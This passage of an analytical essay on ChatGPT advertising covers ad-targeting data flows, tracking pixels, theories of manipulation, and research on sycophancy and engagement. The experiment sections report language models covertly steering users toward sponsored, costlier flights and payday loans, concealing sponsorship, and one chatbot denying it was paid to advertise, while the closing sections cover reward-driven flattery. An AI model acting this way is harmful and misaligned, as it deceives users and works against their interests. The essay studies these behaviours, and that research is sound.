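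That minimum counts the people OpenAI has matched, not the rows in the file, although Bot Mutiny at one point described it as a number of entries. If an advertiser uploaded 40,000 addresses and only 20,000 belonged to ChatGPT users, it could use the list only to exclude people. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000-user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* explained that a small inclusion list would aim a campaign at a handful of identifiable people, whereas a small exclusion list only leaves them out. An advertiser also cannot get around the minimum by including 25,000 people and then excluding all but one, because the remaining group must still contain at least 25,000.

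People on a large customer list can still have something sensitive in common. All 30,000 people on a list might be customers of the same debt adviser, and the advertiser would know that even if OpenAI did not. OpenAI has eligibility and data-use requirements for lists, but it cannot tell from an email address alone how the address got onto a list.

Advertisers can upload the details as they are or hash them first. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can still match it against the hashed addresses of its own users. Hashing therefore protects ChatGPT users much less than it protects people whose details OpenAI does not already have. According to Bot Mutiny, 404 Media asked whether OpenAI hashes details that advertisers upload unhashed, as Meta does, and OpenAI answered only that it accepts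 both kinds. OpenAI deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, but advertisers can keep using the matched audience and adding or removing members.

It is unclear whether turning off ad personalisation removes a user from these audiences. On its help page for users, OpenAI lists advertisers' "targeting selections" among the things it always considers, separately from the signals it uses only when personalisation is on. But it tells advertisers to avoid customer lists in places where personalisation is unavailable, which suggests that the lists depend on it.

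### The tracking pixel

OpenAI also receives information from advertisers' websites through tracking pixels, code that advertisers add to their sites to report what visitors do there. OpenAI's *JavaScript Pixel* describes the company's pixel as a way to measure what happens after someone clicks an ad in ChatGPT. When the shopper clicks a mattress ad, OpenAI adds a reference code to the address of the page that opens. The pixel saves the reference code in a cookie, a small file in her browser. If she later buys the mattress, the pixel can report the sale with the reference code, and OpenAI can connect the purchase to the click.

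Sometimes the code is missing, for instance because she clicked on her phone and bought on her laptop. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes a fallback called automatic advanced matching. The pixel detects customer details that a visitor types into forms on the site, hashes them in the browser and sends the hashes with the report. OpenAI made this the default for new pixels, then switched it on for existing ones on 17 August 2026 unless the advertiser opted out.

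A researcher who writes under the name Buchodi found a further link that does not require a click on any ad. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced how it works:

1. While someone is using ChatGPT, the site creates a random identifier and ties it to their account.
2. OpenAI stores the identifier in a cookie that lasts a year.
3. When the person later visits an advertiser's website, the browser fetches the pixel from OpenAI and sends the cookie with the request.
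4. OpenAI can now connect the visit to the ChatGPT account.

The third step happens before the pixel's own code runs, so a setting inside the pixel cannot prevent it. On Buchodi's phone, 12 commercial websites, including those of Wayfair, HelloFresh and Coursera, sent OpenAI the same identifier. Buchodi also examined several months of traffic from 936 advertisers' pixels. Automatic matching was on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting was known, including the pixels of every lender observed.

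The pixel hashes names, email addresses and phone numbers, skips form fields for things like passwords and diagnoses, and cuts off the part of a web address that often contains search terms. But it keeps the rest of the address, and some of the addresses it sent named a medical condition or belonged to a debt service. OpenAI can therefore receive signs of an illness from a website even though it keeps ads out of conversations about health. Buchodi also found that postcodes and cities reached OpenAI unhashed, although OpenAI tells advertisers that automatic matching sends it no raw customer information. Buchodi and OpenAI may define customer information differently.

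Buchodi saw the cookie work in Chrome on Android but had not tested desktop Chrome. The cookie does not work in iPhone browsers, which block cookies of this kind. Only about one in five ChatGPT sessions produced the token that sets the identifier. Logged-out users could get an anonymous identifier, which lasted at least 27 days in the observed cases.

OpenAI asks users to consent separately to analytics and marketing cookies, and it classes this one as analytics. According to Buchodi, someone who accepts analytics cookies but refuses marketing cookies would still receive it. Buchodi asked OpenAI why, and its support team said it would share the observations internally but did not answer the question.

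None of this proves that OpenAI uses people's visits to other websites to choose their ads, because Buchodi documented only the data OpenAI receives, not how the company uses it. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI uses the pixel to measure and optimise campaigns, and optimising can affect which ads people see. If the pixel data shows that a certain kind of conversation often ends in a sale, OpenAI has a reason to favour such conversations when it places ads for a campaign that aims for sales.

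### Two meanings of "private"

OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers covers who receives the text of a chat, not how OpenAI itself uses that text to choose ads. The mattress companies in the auction never learned about the shopper's separation, but OpenAI used it to choose which company's ad to show her.

OpenAI's rules on what advertisers can see are fairly strict. Advertisers receive totals such as views, clicks, spending and conversions, but no chats, memories, names or email addresses. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers cannot see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match ads to chats, and that the company has no plans to report which prompts led to an ad. Google, by contrast, shows search advertisers many of the searches that triggered their ads. If someone messages an advertiser through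 a ChatGPT ad, the advertiser sees only those messages.

A click can still reveal something about a chat to an advertiser that hasn't read it. A furniture shop could, for example, run one group of ads with the hint "people moving out of a shared home" and put its own label in the link, which OpenAI allows. Anyone who arrives through that link has probably been discussing such a move. Hints are inexact, so this is only a guess, but if the visitor orders a lamp, the shop can attach the guess to a name and address.

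OpenAI's secrecy towards advertisers also makes the system harder to examine. A site called ChatGPT Ad Library sends prompts to ChatGPT and records the ads that come back. Bot Mutiny reported that the site had collected at least 43,410 ads by October. Such a collection can show which ads follow which prompts, but not which past chat or memory decided an ad auction for a real person. OpenAI holds that information internally, which supports Hitzig's complaint that outsiders lack the tools to understand such advertising.

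OpenAI's ban on ads near sensitive topics also requires software to analyze conversations. The software has to detect that a chat is about depression before it can keep ads out of it. It therefore has to classify conversations that will never carry an ad, as well as those that will. No person has to read them, and OpenAI could discard the classification straight afterwards.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how a language model could reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of highly personal questions. Even a very good classifier would make many mistakes at that scale. If 5% of the 2.6 billion daily messages counted in July 2025 were sensitive and the classifier detected 99% of those, it would miss 1.3 million a day. Many of those would come from people who see no ads. The percentages are illustrative because OpenAI's help pages don't give an error rate.

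Some chats are hard to classify even in principle. The man in the earlier example who asked about bed rails, high-fibre breakfasts and bigger handwriting never mentioned an illness. A classifier that looked only at the current chat could reasonably treat the bed rail as ordinary shopping and allow an ad. One that combined all his messages might detect a health matter, but only by inferring something he might want nobody to infer. Stronger protection against badly placed ads can thus require closer analysis of what people have written. OpenAI could avoid some of this by showing ads only in chats that are clearly about shopping, but it would then have fewer places to sell ads.

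### The European arrangement

OpenAI told users in October 2026 that personalised ads, the part of the system that worries Hitzig most, are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the 27 European Union countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). OpenAI's sentence does not mention the United Kingdom, which is outside the European Economic Area.

Ads can still run in these countries, but they are contextual. OpenAI gives instructions for campaigns aimed at these countries and advises advertisers to avoid customer lists there "while ads personalization is unavailable". OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* says more loosely that whether the system may use a person's wider ChatGPT history depends on their country and settings.

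OpenAI does not explain the exception on these pages, but European law is a likely reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to stop a company from using their personal data for direct marketing. It also sets tighter limits on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation. All of these subjects turn up in chat histories, so a company would need a lawful way to handle such data if it used the histories to personalise ads.

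Under the European arrangement, the shopper's month-old chat about her separation should play no part in choosing her mattress ad. The separation could still affect the choice if she mentioned it in the current chat. OpenAI may also change the arrangement later, since the word "initially" suggests a delay rather than a permanent decision. So far, the arrangement shows that OpenAI can run ads in ChatGPT without drawing on the whole archive, but not whether those ads earn enough for OpenAI to want to continue.

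## Whether advertising in a chatbot can manipulate people

In the mattress auction, an old chat about a separation changed which ad the shopper saw. It is unclear from the auction alone whether this helped her or took advantage of her. Experiments since 2024 have tested how advertising in chatbots affects people. The very large effects come from chatbots that promote products inside their own answers, a practice OpenAI's rules forbid.

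### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A vulnerability may be common to most people, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or specific to one person, such as a particular fear or debt. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons the person can weigh. Coercion is also open, but it leaves the person no reasonable alternative.

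Susser and colleagues wrote that it was easy to imagine banks aiming ads for high-interest loans at desperate people, and drug companies aiming ads at people they suspect are in a health crisis. Both examples are close to Hitzig's concern, but Susser and colleagues did not present either as a documented case.

Some philosophers think manipulation can be open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips but still call them manipulative. Its list of typical tactics includes drawing someone's attention to something they fear and then heightening the fear, which an advertiser can do openly. Philosophers have defined manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as a kind of pressure, and they have not agreed on one definition.

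The choice of definition matters for ChatGPT because its ads are labelled, so the attempt to sell something is not covert. The reason a user was shown a particular ad may still be hidden, although OpenAI lets users ask for it. Whether such an ad could count as manipulation for Susser and colleagues would depend partly on how much the explanation revealed. They also require intention, which a system that has merely learned which ads frightened people click on may lack. The broader definition, influence that gets round a person's judgment by hiding something or exploiting a weakness, covers both cases, and the effect on the frightened person is the same whether or not anyone planned it.

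Giving people relevant information is not manipulation, even when a company pays to deliver it. Someone who needs a mattress gains from learning that a good one costs $300 less elsewhere. An advertiser can make only true statements and still mislead by leaving out inconvenient facts, but accurate advertising is still the least suspect kind. Philosophers have long argued about other kinds. Robert Arrington held in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone. Later that decade, Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising can manipulate people when it does not inform them. In 1997, Michael Phillips collected evidence that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its power.

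Whether advertising in a chatbot can manipulate people is partly a question of fact. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that manipulative technology harms people by reducing their autonomy has to show it with evidence.

### Three ways to exploit a worry

A hypothetical 45-year-old man tells ChatGPT late one night that his heart has been fluttering for a week and that his father died of a heart attack at 46. ChatGPT replies that flutters are common and usually harmless, lists the symptoms that need urgent care, and suggests that he see a doctor. A company sells a $150 home monitor that can detect some irregular heart rhythms but not heart attacks. The company could reach him by three routes.

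**Timing.** The company shows him the same ad as everyone else, but when he is frightened. OpenAI's rule on sensitive topics should keep the ad out of the chat about his heart. But the next evening he asks for a beginner's running plan, and a system that drew on past chats could show him the monitor ad then. The ad saves him a search if he would also have wanted a monitor when calm. But if it works only because he is afraid, it exploits a weakness, even if everything in it is true.

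**Tailoring** changes the message itself to fit a person's fear. Other runners see "Get more from your training", but a runner whose father has died sees "At your age, can you afford to wait?" and does not know that the death helped to select that line. In ChatGPT, the advertiser writes the headline in advance, and OpenAI's model adds only a neutral introduction. Tailoring could still happen if an advertiser supplied several headlines and the system learned which one worked on which users.

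In **sponsored steering**, ChatGPT recommends the monitor in its answer because the company has paid. It might focus on a cheaper device's faults or leave out the suggestion to see a doctor. The man thinks he is getting advice, so he has little reason to be on guard. This is the clearest case of hidden influence, and it would break OpenAI's promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers.

An ad that stated the monitor's price and explained what it can and cannot detect would give him reasons to buy it or not. He might see that ad because of the same earlier chat. Using private information is therefore not enough to make an ad manipulative, although he may object to that use on privacy grounds.

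### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

The most thorough evidence on steering people toward sponsored products comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books, and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

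The first experiment, in January 2026, had three groups. One used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Another used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first in a row of recommendations but described every book neutrally. The third used a chatbot instructed to persuade people to take the sponsored books. None of these groups saw a label on the sponsored books.

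In the second experiment, in February, everyone used the persuasive chatbot. One group got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. For the other group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
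| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Replacing search with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Only chat placement beat the 20% expected by chance, but the 4.4-point gap between chat and search could easily have been luck. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of search to 10 in favour of chat. That rules out an effect as large as that of active persuasion, but chat could still have a modest advantage, and a few extra points would be worth a lot of money to a business the size of ChatGPT.

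Telling the chatbot to persuade had a far larger effect than moving the books around. The researchers used five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them. The chatbots rarely made things up. They praised sponsored books lavishly, linked them to what the person had said, and wrote 67 more words about them on average than about the others. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Running down the alternatives in this way predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. But the researchers left the tactics in each conversation to the chatbot, so they could not establish that any one tactic caused the choice.

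In the symptom example, ChatGPT could promote the heart monitor without exaggerating what it can do. It could describe the monitor at length and mention a doctor's appointment only briefly, with a remark about waiting times.

#### Labels and detection

The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that labels work, but it does not prove that they fail, because the data are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points and the labelled and unlabelled groups were in separate experiments run about two weeks apart. Even with a 12-point reduction, close to half the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book. In some conversations, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

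The researchers measured detection accuracy by asking people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. A person's score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored about 80% of the time.

The 35.1% for the labelled group probably understates how many people noticed the labels, because someone could read the label, consider the arrangement fair and answer that there was no bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

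#### Did people regret it?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let people decide again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

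Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. This interpretation has some support, because people steered towards a book valued it as much as people who had chosen with less interference. But most participants in every group gave up a book worth $7.40 on average for $1, so their conviction cannot have been very deep. People also had little to regret, because the software had picked the sponsored books at random from titles that fitted the request, so they were no worse than the rest. The results could be quite different if the sponsored product were worse.

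### Dearer flights and payday loans

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models rather than people, and made the sponsored product the worse option. Each model played the assistant of a flight-booking company, whose instructions suggested favouring certain airlines without strictly requiring it. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the assistant had two to offer, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

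Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. When a customer named an unsponsored flight and asked to book it, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored one in over 80% of trials. The models did not invent facts about the flights, but when they suggested a sponsored alternative, they did not mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

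The models also responded to clues about the customer's income, recommending the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of those who seemed poor. In this case personal information gave poorer customers some protection, but not reliably. When customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one about a fifth of the time.

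The worst results concerned a customer in financial trouble. When the sponsors were payday lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended a payday loan in 71% of trials. Susser and colleagues had imagined a similar case seven years earlier, but with a bank choosing its targets rather than an assistant recommending the loan in conversation.

These models were following instructions that OpenAI says it does not give to ChatGPT, so the results suggest only what might happen if it did. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, many improved, but GPT-5.1 still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. OpenAI says it keeps information about sponsors away from the answering model, which looks much safer than giving the model that information and asking it to be fair.

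#### A short request that undid the steering

*Just Ask for a Table*, a follow-up by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), found that asking for a neutral comparison table is a simple defence. The researchers repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Without any defence, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. When the customer first asked for the table, in a request of about twenty words, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%.

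The request worked so well partly because the sponsored flight's fault was its price, which a table makes obvious. A table of heart monitors would not show the man with the flutters that he might not need one. Customers also have to think to ask, and most people in the book experiments suspected nothing.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o still promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8%. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or payday loans, even to warn against them, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this hardly affected the total. Maier and colleagues thought that better-informed users and price-comparison sites could limit steering towards more expensive flights. They did not think either would solve the problem of harmful loans, and suggested safety training for the models instead.

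### How people react to ads inside answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested chatbot advertising on people, who, unlike simulated customers, can feel deceived. They gave 179 participants a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, told them they were assessing its personality, and had them use it for about half an hour. For some participants, the chatbot mentioned products in its answers, chosen using the current topic and a profile of the person's background, interests and personality that it inferred from the chats. Some of these participants also saw a small "Sponsored" link, which opened an explanation and their profile.

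Most participants shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook advertising links for sources. Participants rated GPT-4o's answers containing unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than its answers without ads, but this advantage did not appear with GPT-3.5, the weaker model, whose ads were clumsier.

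About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link overlooked it, and only three or four opened it. More asked the chatbot directly. One participant complained that the chatbot had at first denied being paid to advertise. Another read the profile and found it not entirely accurate but still "creepy". After the researchers brought up advertising, many participants described ads in chatbots as manipulative or intrusive.

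The study is good evidence that people can mistake an ad for advice and resent it later. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of personalisation, because it included no unpersonalised ads for comparison. It also measured opinions, not purchases, and only about 30 people used each version of the chatbot.

OpenAI labels its ads and keeps them separate from the answer, which avoids much of this confusion. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested where people prefer to see ads by placing the same ad before, early in, late in or after the answer in 258 conversations, with and without a label. In more than 18,000 judgments, labelling moved people's preference towards the end of the answer, which is where OpenAI puts its ads. Positions that made an ad easier to notice tended to be less popular. The researchers asked people which ad they would click if they had to click one, and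 did not observe real clicks. The results suggest that OpenAI chose a format people find relatively tolerable, but they don't show how a frightened person would respond to an ad in that format.

### What private information adds

Hitzig's warning depends on how much more persuasive an archive of chats makes ads, and most research on this uses much less detailed information than a chat history. In the best-known field study, published in 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues advertised on Facebook to people whose likes suggested a certain personality. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, they wrote some ads for extraverts and others for introverts. Across their experiments, ads that matched people's personality brought in up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that did not.

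Those percentages are changes in very small numbers. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. A 50% increase is valuable to a retailer, but nearly everyone who saw a matching ad still bought nothing.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson also criticized the method in 2018. They pointed out that Facebook's software looks for people likely to respond to each ad separately, rather than showing the ads to a random part of the chosen audience. If it found keener shoppers for the matching ads than for the others, the matching ads would sell more even if personality made no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The objection still applies to any comparison that lets an advertising system decide who sees which ad, and that would include most comparisons of ads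 in ChatGPT.

Language models make tailoring easy, because a model can write a different message for every reader. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads written by a language model with ads written by human experts. In the first study, both wrote for people high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. The 400 participants chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time, about as often as the experts' ads. In a second study with 800 participants, the ads used general appeals such as authority and popularity instead of personality, and participants chose the model's ads 59.1% of the time. Because both sides tailored their ads in the first study, it did not measure how much the tailoring helped.

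Other experiments have measured that more directly, with mixed results. In their review, Meguellati and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and others in which messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles worked better than untailored ones. They also cite an earlier experiment by Salvi, in which GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and gender, and out-argued human debaters about two-thirds of the time. That figure compares a model with people, so it reflects the model's general skill as well as any effect of the personal facts. But Argyle and colleagues found that tailoring added only modestly to a good general message, and Hackenburg and colleagues found limited average gains from fitting political messages to the reader.

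In the largest test, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model to persuade, or giving it better instructions, made much more difference. The more persuasive models were often less accurate.

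These results should lower expectations of how much a few facts about a person can help to persuade them. They are weaker evidence about an archive of intimate conversations, which might reveal that a 45-year-old man's heart flutters and that his father died at 46, as well as that he votes Labour. Political opinions may also be harder to change than a choice between two gadgets. And a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring did nothing for 95 people in a hundred but made the other five 20 points more likely to buy, the average effect would be one point. Those five could be the people Hitzig is worried about, but none of these studies shows that this happens.

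#### The combination nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested the kind of advertising that worries Hitzig, which combines private information from past chats with an ad outside the answer. The largest effects came from persuasion inside the answer. Chat placement in the book experiments was the closest match to ChatGPT's format, and it did not differ significantly from search. But the sponsored books appeared unlabeled among the chatbot's own recommendations, whereas OpenAI labels its ads and puts them below the answer. These differences could have made chat placement more effective than a ChatGPT ad.

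In other ways, the experiment may understate how persuasive ads in ChatGPT could be. The software chose the sponsored books at random, while OpenAI looks for an ad that fits the person and the conversation. The persuasive chatbots linked books to what people had just told them, but had no record of earlier conversations. Each participant also used the chatbot only once, whereas some ChatGPT users have built up months of habit and perhaps dependence.

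### Are the tools missing?

In the essay that DT Next reprinted, Hitzig wrote that "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent" this kind of manipulation. The experiments above show that researchers can measure influence in chatbots quite precisely when they control the chatbot. They lack access to the information they would need to do this on ChatGPT.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

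influence = P(choice with the intervention) − P(choice without it)

Both probabilities have to refer to the same kind of user in the same situation. In the book experiments, the second probability was known to be 20% because the software assigned sponsorship at random. Active persuasion therefore had an influence of 61.2 − 20 = 41.2 percentage points, and chat placement had an influence of 6.8 percentage points.

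Outsiders do not know the second probability for a real ad in ChatGPT. They can't find it by comparing people who saw the ad with other users, because people who worry about their hearts buy more heart monitors anyway. Suppose the heart monitor ad goes to 1,000 people who have mentioned heart trouble, and 30 of them buy one. Among 1,000 other users who did not see the ad, five do. The difference is 25 sales, but if 28 of the 30 would have bought a monitor without the ad, it produced only two. To find out, someone has to withhold the ad at random from some of the worried users, and only OpenAI can do that.

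Volunteers can share their chats and the ads they received, and researchers can create simulated accounts, but neither method provides that missing comparison. A simple comparison of sales in the United States and Europe, where ads do not use past chats, would not settle the question either, because Americans and Europeans differ in too many other ways, including the products offered to them.

Researchers also can't simply replace people with language models. Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to predict human judgments about ads, and even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. Using a model to grade replies can also produce misleading results. In the flight tests, Maier and colleagues' first attempt to repeat the work of Wu and colleagues gave a sponsored rate of 4.7% instead of the expected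 65% or so, because the model grading the replies had run out of space before giving its verdicts. A regulator who saw only the 4.7% figure might have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

Qiu and Mei distinguish paid mentions of a product from changes in how an answer frames a subject, in what it leads people to do next, and in what they come to want over time. Paid mentions are easier to detect, because an auditor can search an answer for a brand name. To detect a change of framing, the auditor needs to know what the answer would have been without the commercial motive. To detect slow changes in preferences, the auditor would have to follow people for months or years.

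#### An experiment OpenAI could run

OpenAI could test the central claim on adults who have personalisation switched on and agree to take part. It would assign them at random to four groups:

1. People who see no ads.
2. People who see ads chosen from the current chat alone.
3. People who see ads chosen with the help of their archive.
4. People who see ads chosen with an archive from which OpenAI has removed anything about health, money troubles, grief or relationships.

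The ads would need to come from the same pool of advertisers for every group that sees them. OpenAI would record purchases and, where it could, returns. A month later it would tell a random half of the buyers which information had led to the ad, then ask all the buyers whether they would make the same choice again.

The results would support Hitzig if ads based on the full archive raised sales but ads based on the edited one did not, and if the extra buyers were more likely to regret the purchase, especially once they knew why they had seen the ad. If people bought more and were just as happy with their purchases, her fear would look exaggerated. If ads based on the full archive sold no more than ads based on the current chat, OpenAI would be gaining very little from using people's past conversations.

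The experiment would need millions of people. Suppose one person in a thousand buys something after seeing contextual ads, and the researchers want to detect a 10% increase, to 1.1 in a thousand. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they would need about 1.6 million people in each group, including around 1,600 buyers to ask about regret. No university could recruit that many people, but they would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

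Large advertising platforms already measure how much their ads increase sales by withholding them from random groups, so the basic method is familiar. Measuring regret is less routine, and OpenAI would have little commercial reason to publish an unwelcome result. The experiment would also deliberately show some people ads that might exploit them. An outside ethics board could require OpenAI to leave out anyone in an acute crisis, but the results would then omit the people most open to manipulation.

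## Engagement, flattery and dependence

Hitzig suspected that OpenAI's pursuit of daily users was already eroding its principles. That concern would stand even if ads chosen from past chats turned out to be harmless. She argued that a more flattering chatbot can make people feel dependent on it.

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to make people use it more often or for longer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. Hitzig thinks engagement optimisation has probably led to sycophancy. Together with her fears about advertising, this forms an argument with five steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

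| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI trains or selects models using signs of approval and return visits | OpenAI confirms the use of approval; employees told the press about return visits |
| This makes answers more flattering | OpenAI believes it helped to do so in April 2025 |
| Flattering answers make people rely on the chatbot more | Experiments lasting up to a few weeks support this, mostly for trust and intentions |
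| People who rely on it more also confide more | Mostly conjecture |
| More use and more confiding create more chances to sell ads | Likely for use; conjecture for confiding |

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it praised them too much. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

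OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. During training, the model answers sample prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

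A small example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flatterer. Suppose training scores each answer as follows, where w is the weight given to approval:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

In an invented example, an honest reply about the cereal cafe scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval has a weight of 0.2 in the total and quality makes up the rest, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.67. The totals are equal when approval's weight is 0.4, and at 0.5 the flattering reply leads by 0.775 to 0.70. OpenAI has not published its own numbers.

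Besides training its models, OpenAI had to choose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates and tried the best few on some users in A/B tests. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

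OpenAI gives a similar account. It says that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", that the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and that it was wrong to trust the positive signals from users. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure but does not mention daily returns, so the evidence that return visits helped HH to win comes from the employees.

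Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which Altman also seems to have considered too sycophantic, since he complained about the last couple of updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

The episode gives Hitzig a better example of erosion than she may have realised. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, yet the company let favourable user data outweigh its testers' doubts. But it reversed the decision within days and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. There is also no evidence that it set out to make ChatGPT flattering, as Hitzig's wording could suggest.

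### Daily users before there were ads

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, which some employees found odd because the company had mainly cared about impressive research. By April 2025, how many users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. That August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo set a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

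Two months later, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that ChatGPT's usage had plateaued since the summer while Google's Gemini was growing quickly. Altman told employees to delay work on advertising and put more work into ChatGPT itself in order to win users.

The withdrawn update and the 5% goal both came before OpenAI had shown any ads in ChatGPT, so advertising revenue cannot have caused them. Competition and subscriptions each gave OpenAI enough reason to pursue daily users, and would still do so if ads were banned. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after users attached to it protested at its removal, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleges that emotional dependence pushes people towards paid plans, Quartz (2026) reported.

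The same history also makes Hitzig's forecast more plausible. If OpenAI let return visits influence its choice of model when it had no ads, it has more reason to do so now that extra visits can bring in ad revenue. Employees were already working on ads by December 2025, so the hope of ad revenue may have contributed to the push for users.

OpenAI's reply is that it wants ChatGPT to be useful to people rather than to hold their attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In October 2026, OpenAI still told users, "We don't optimize for time spent".

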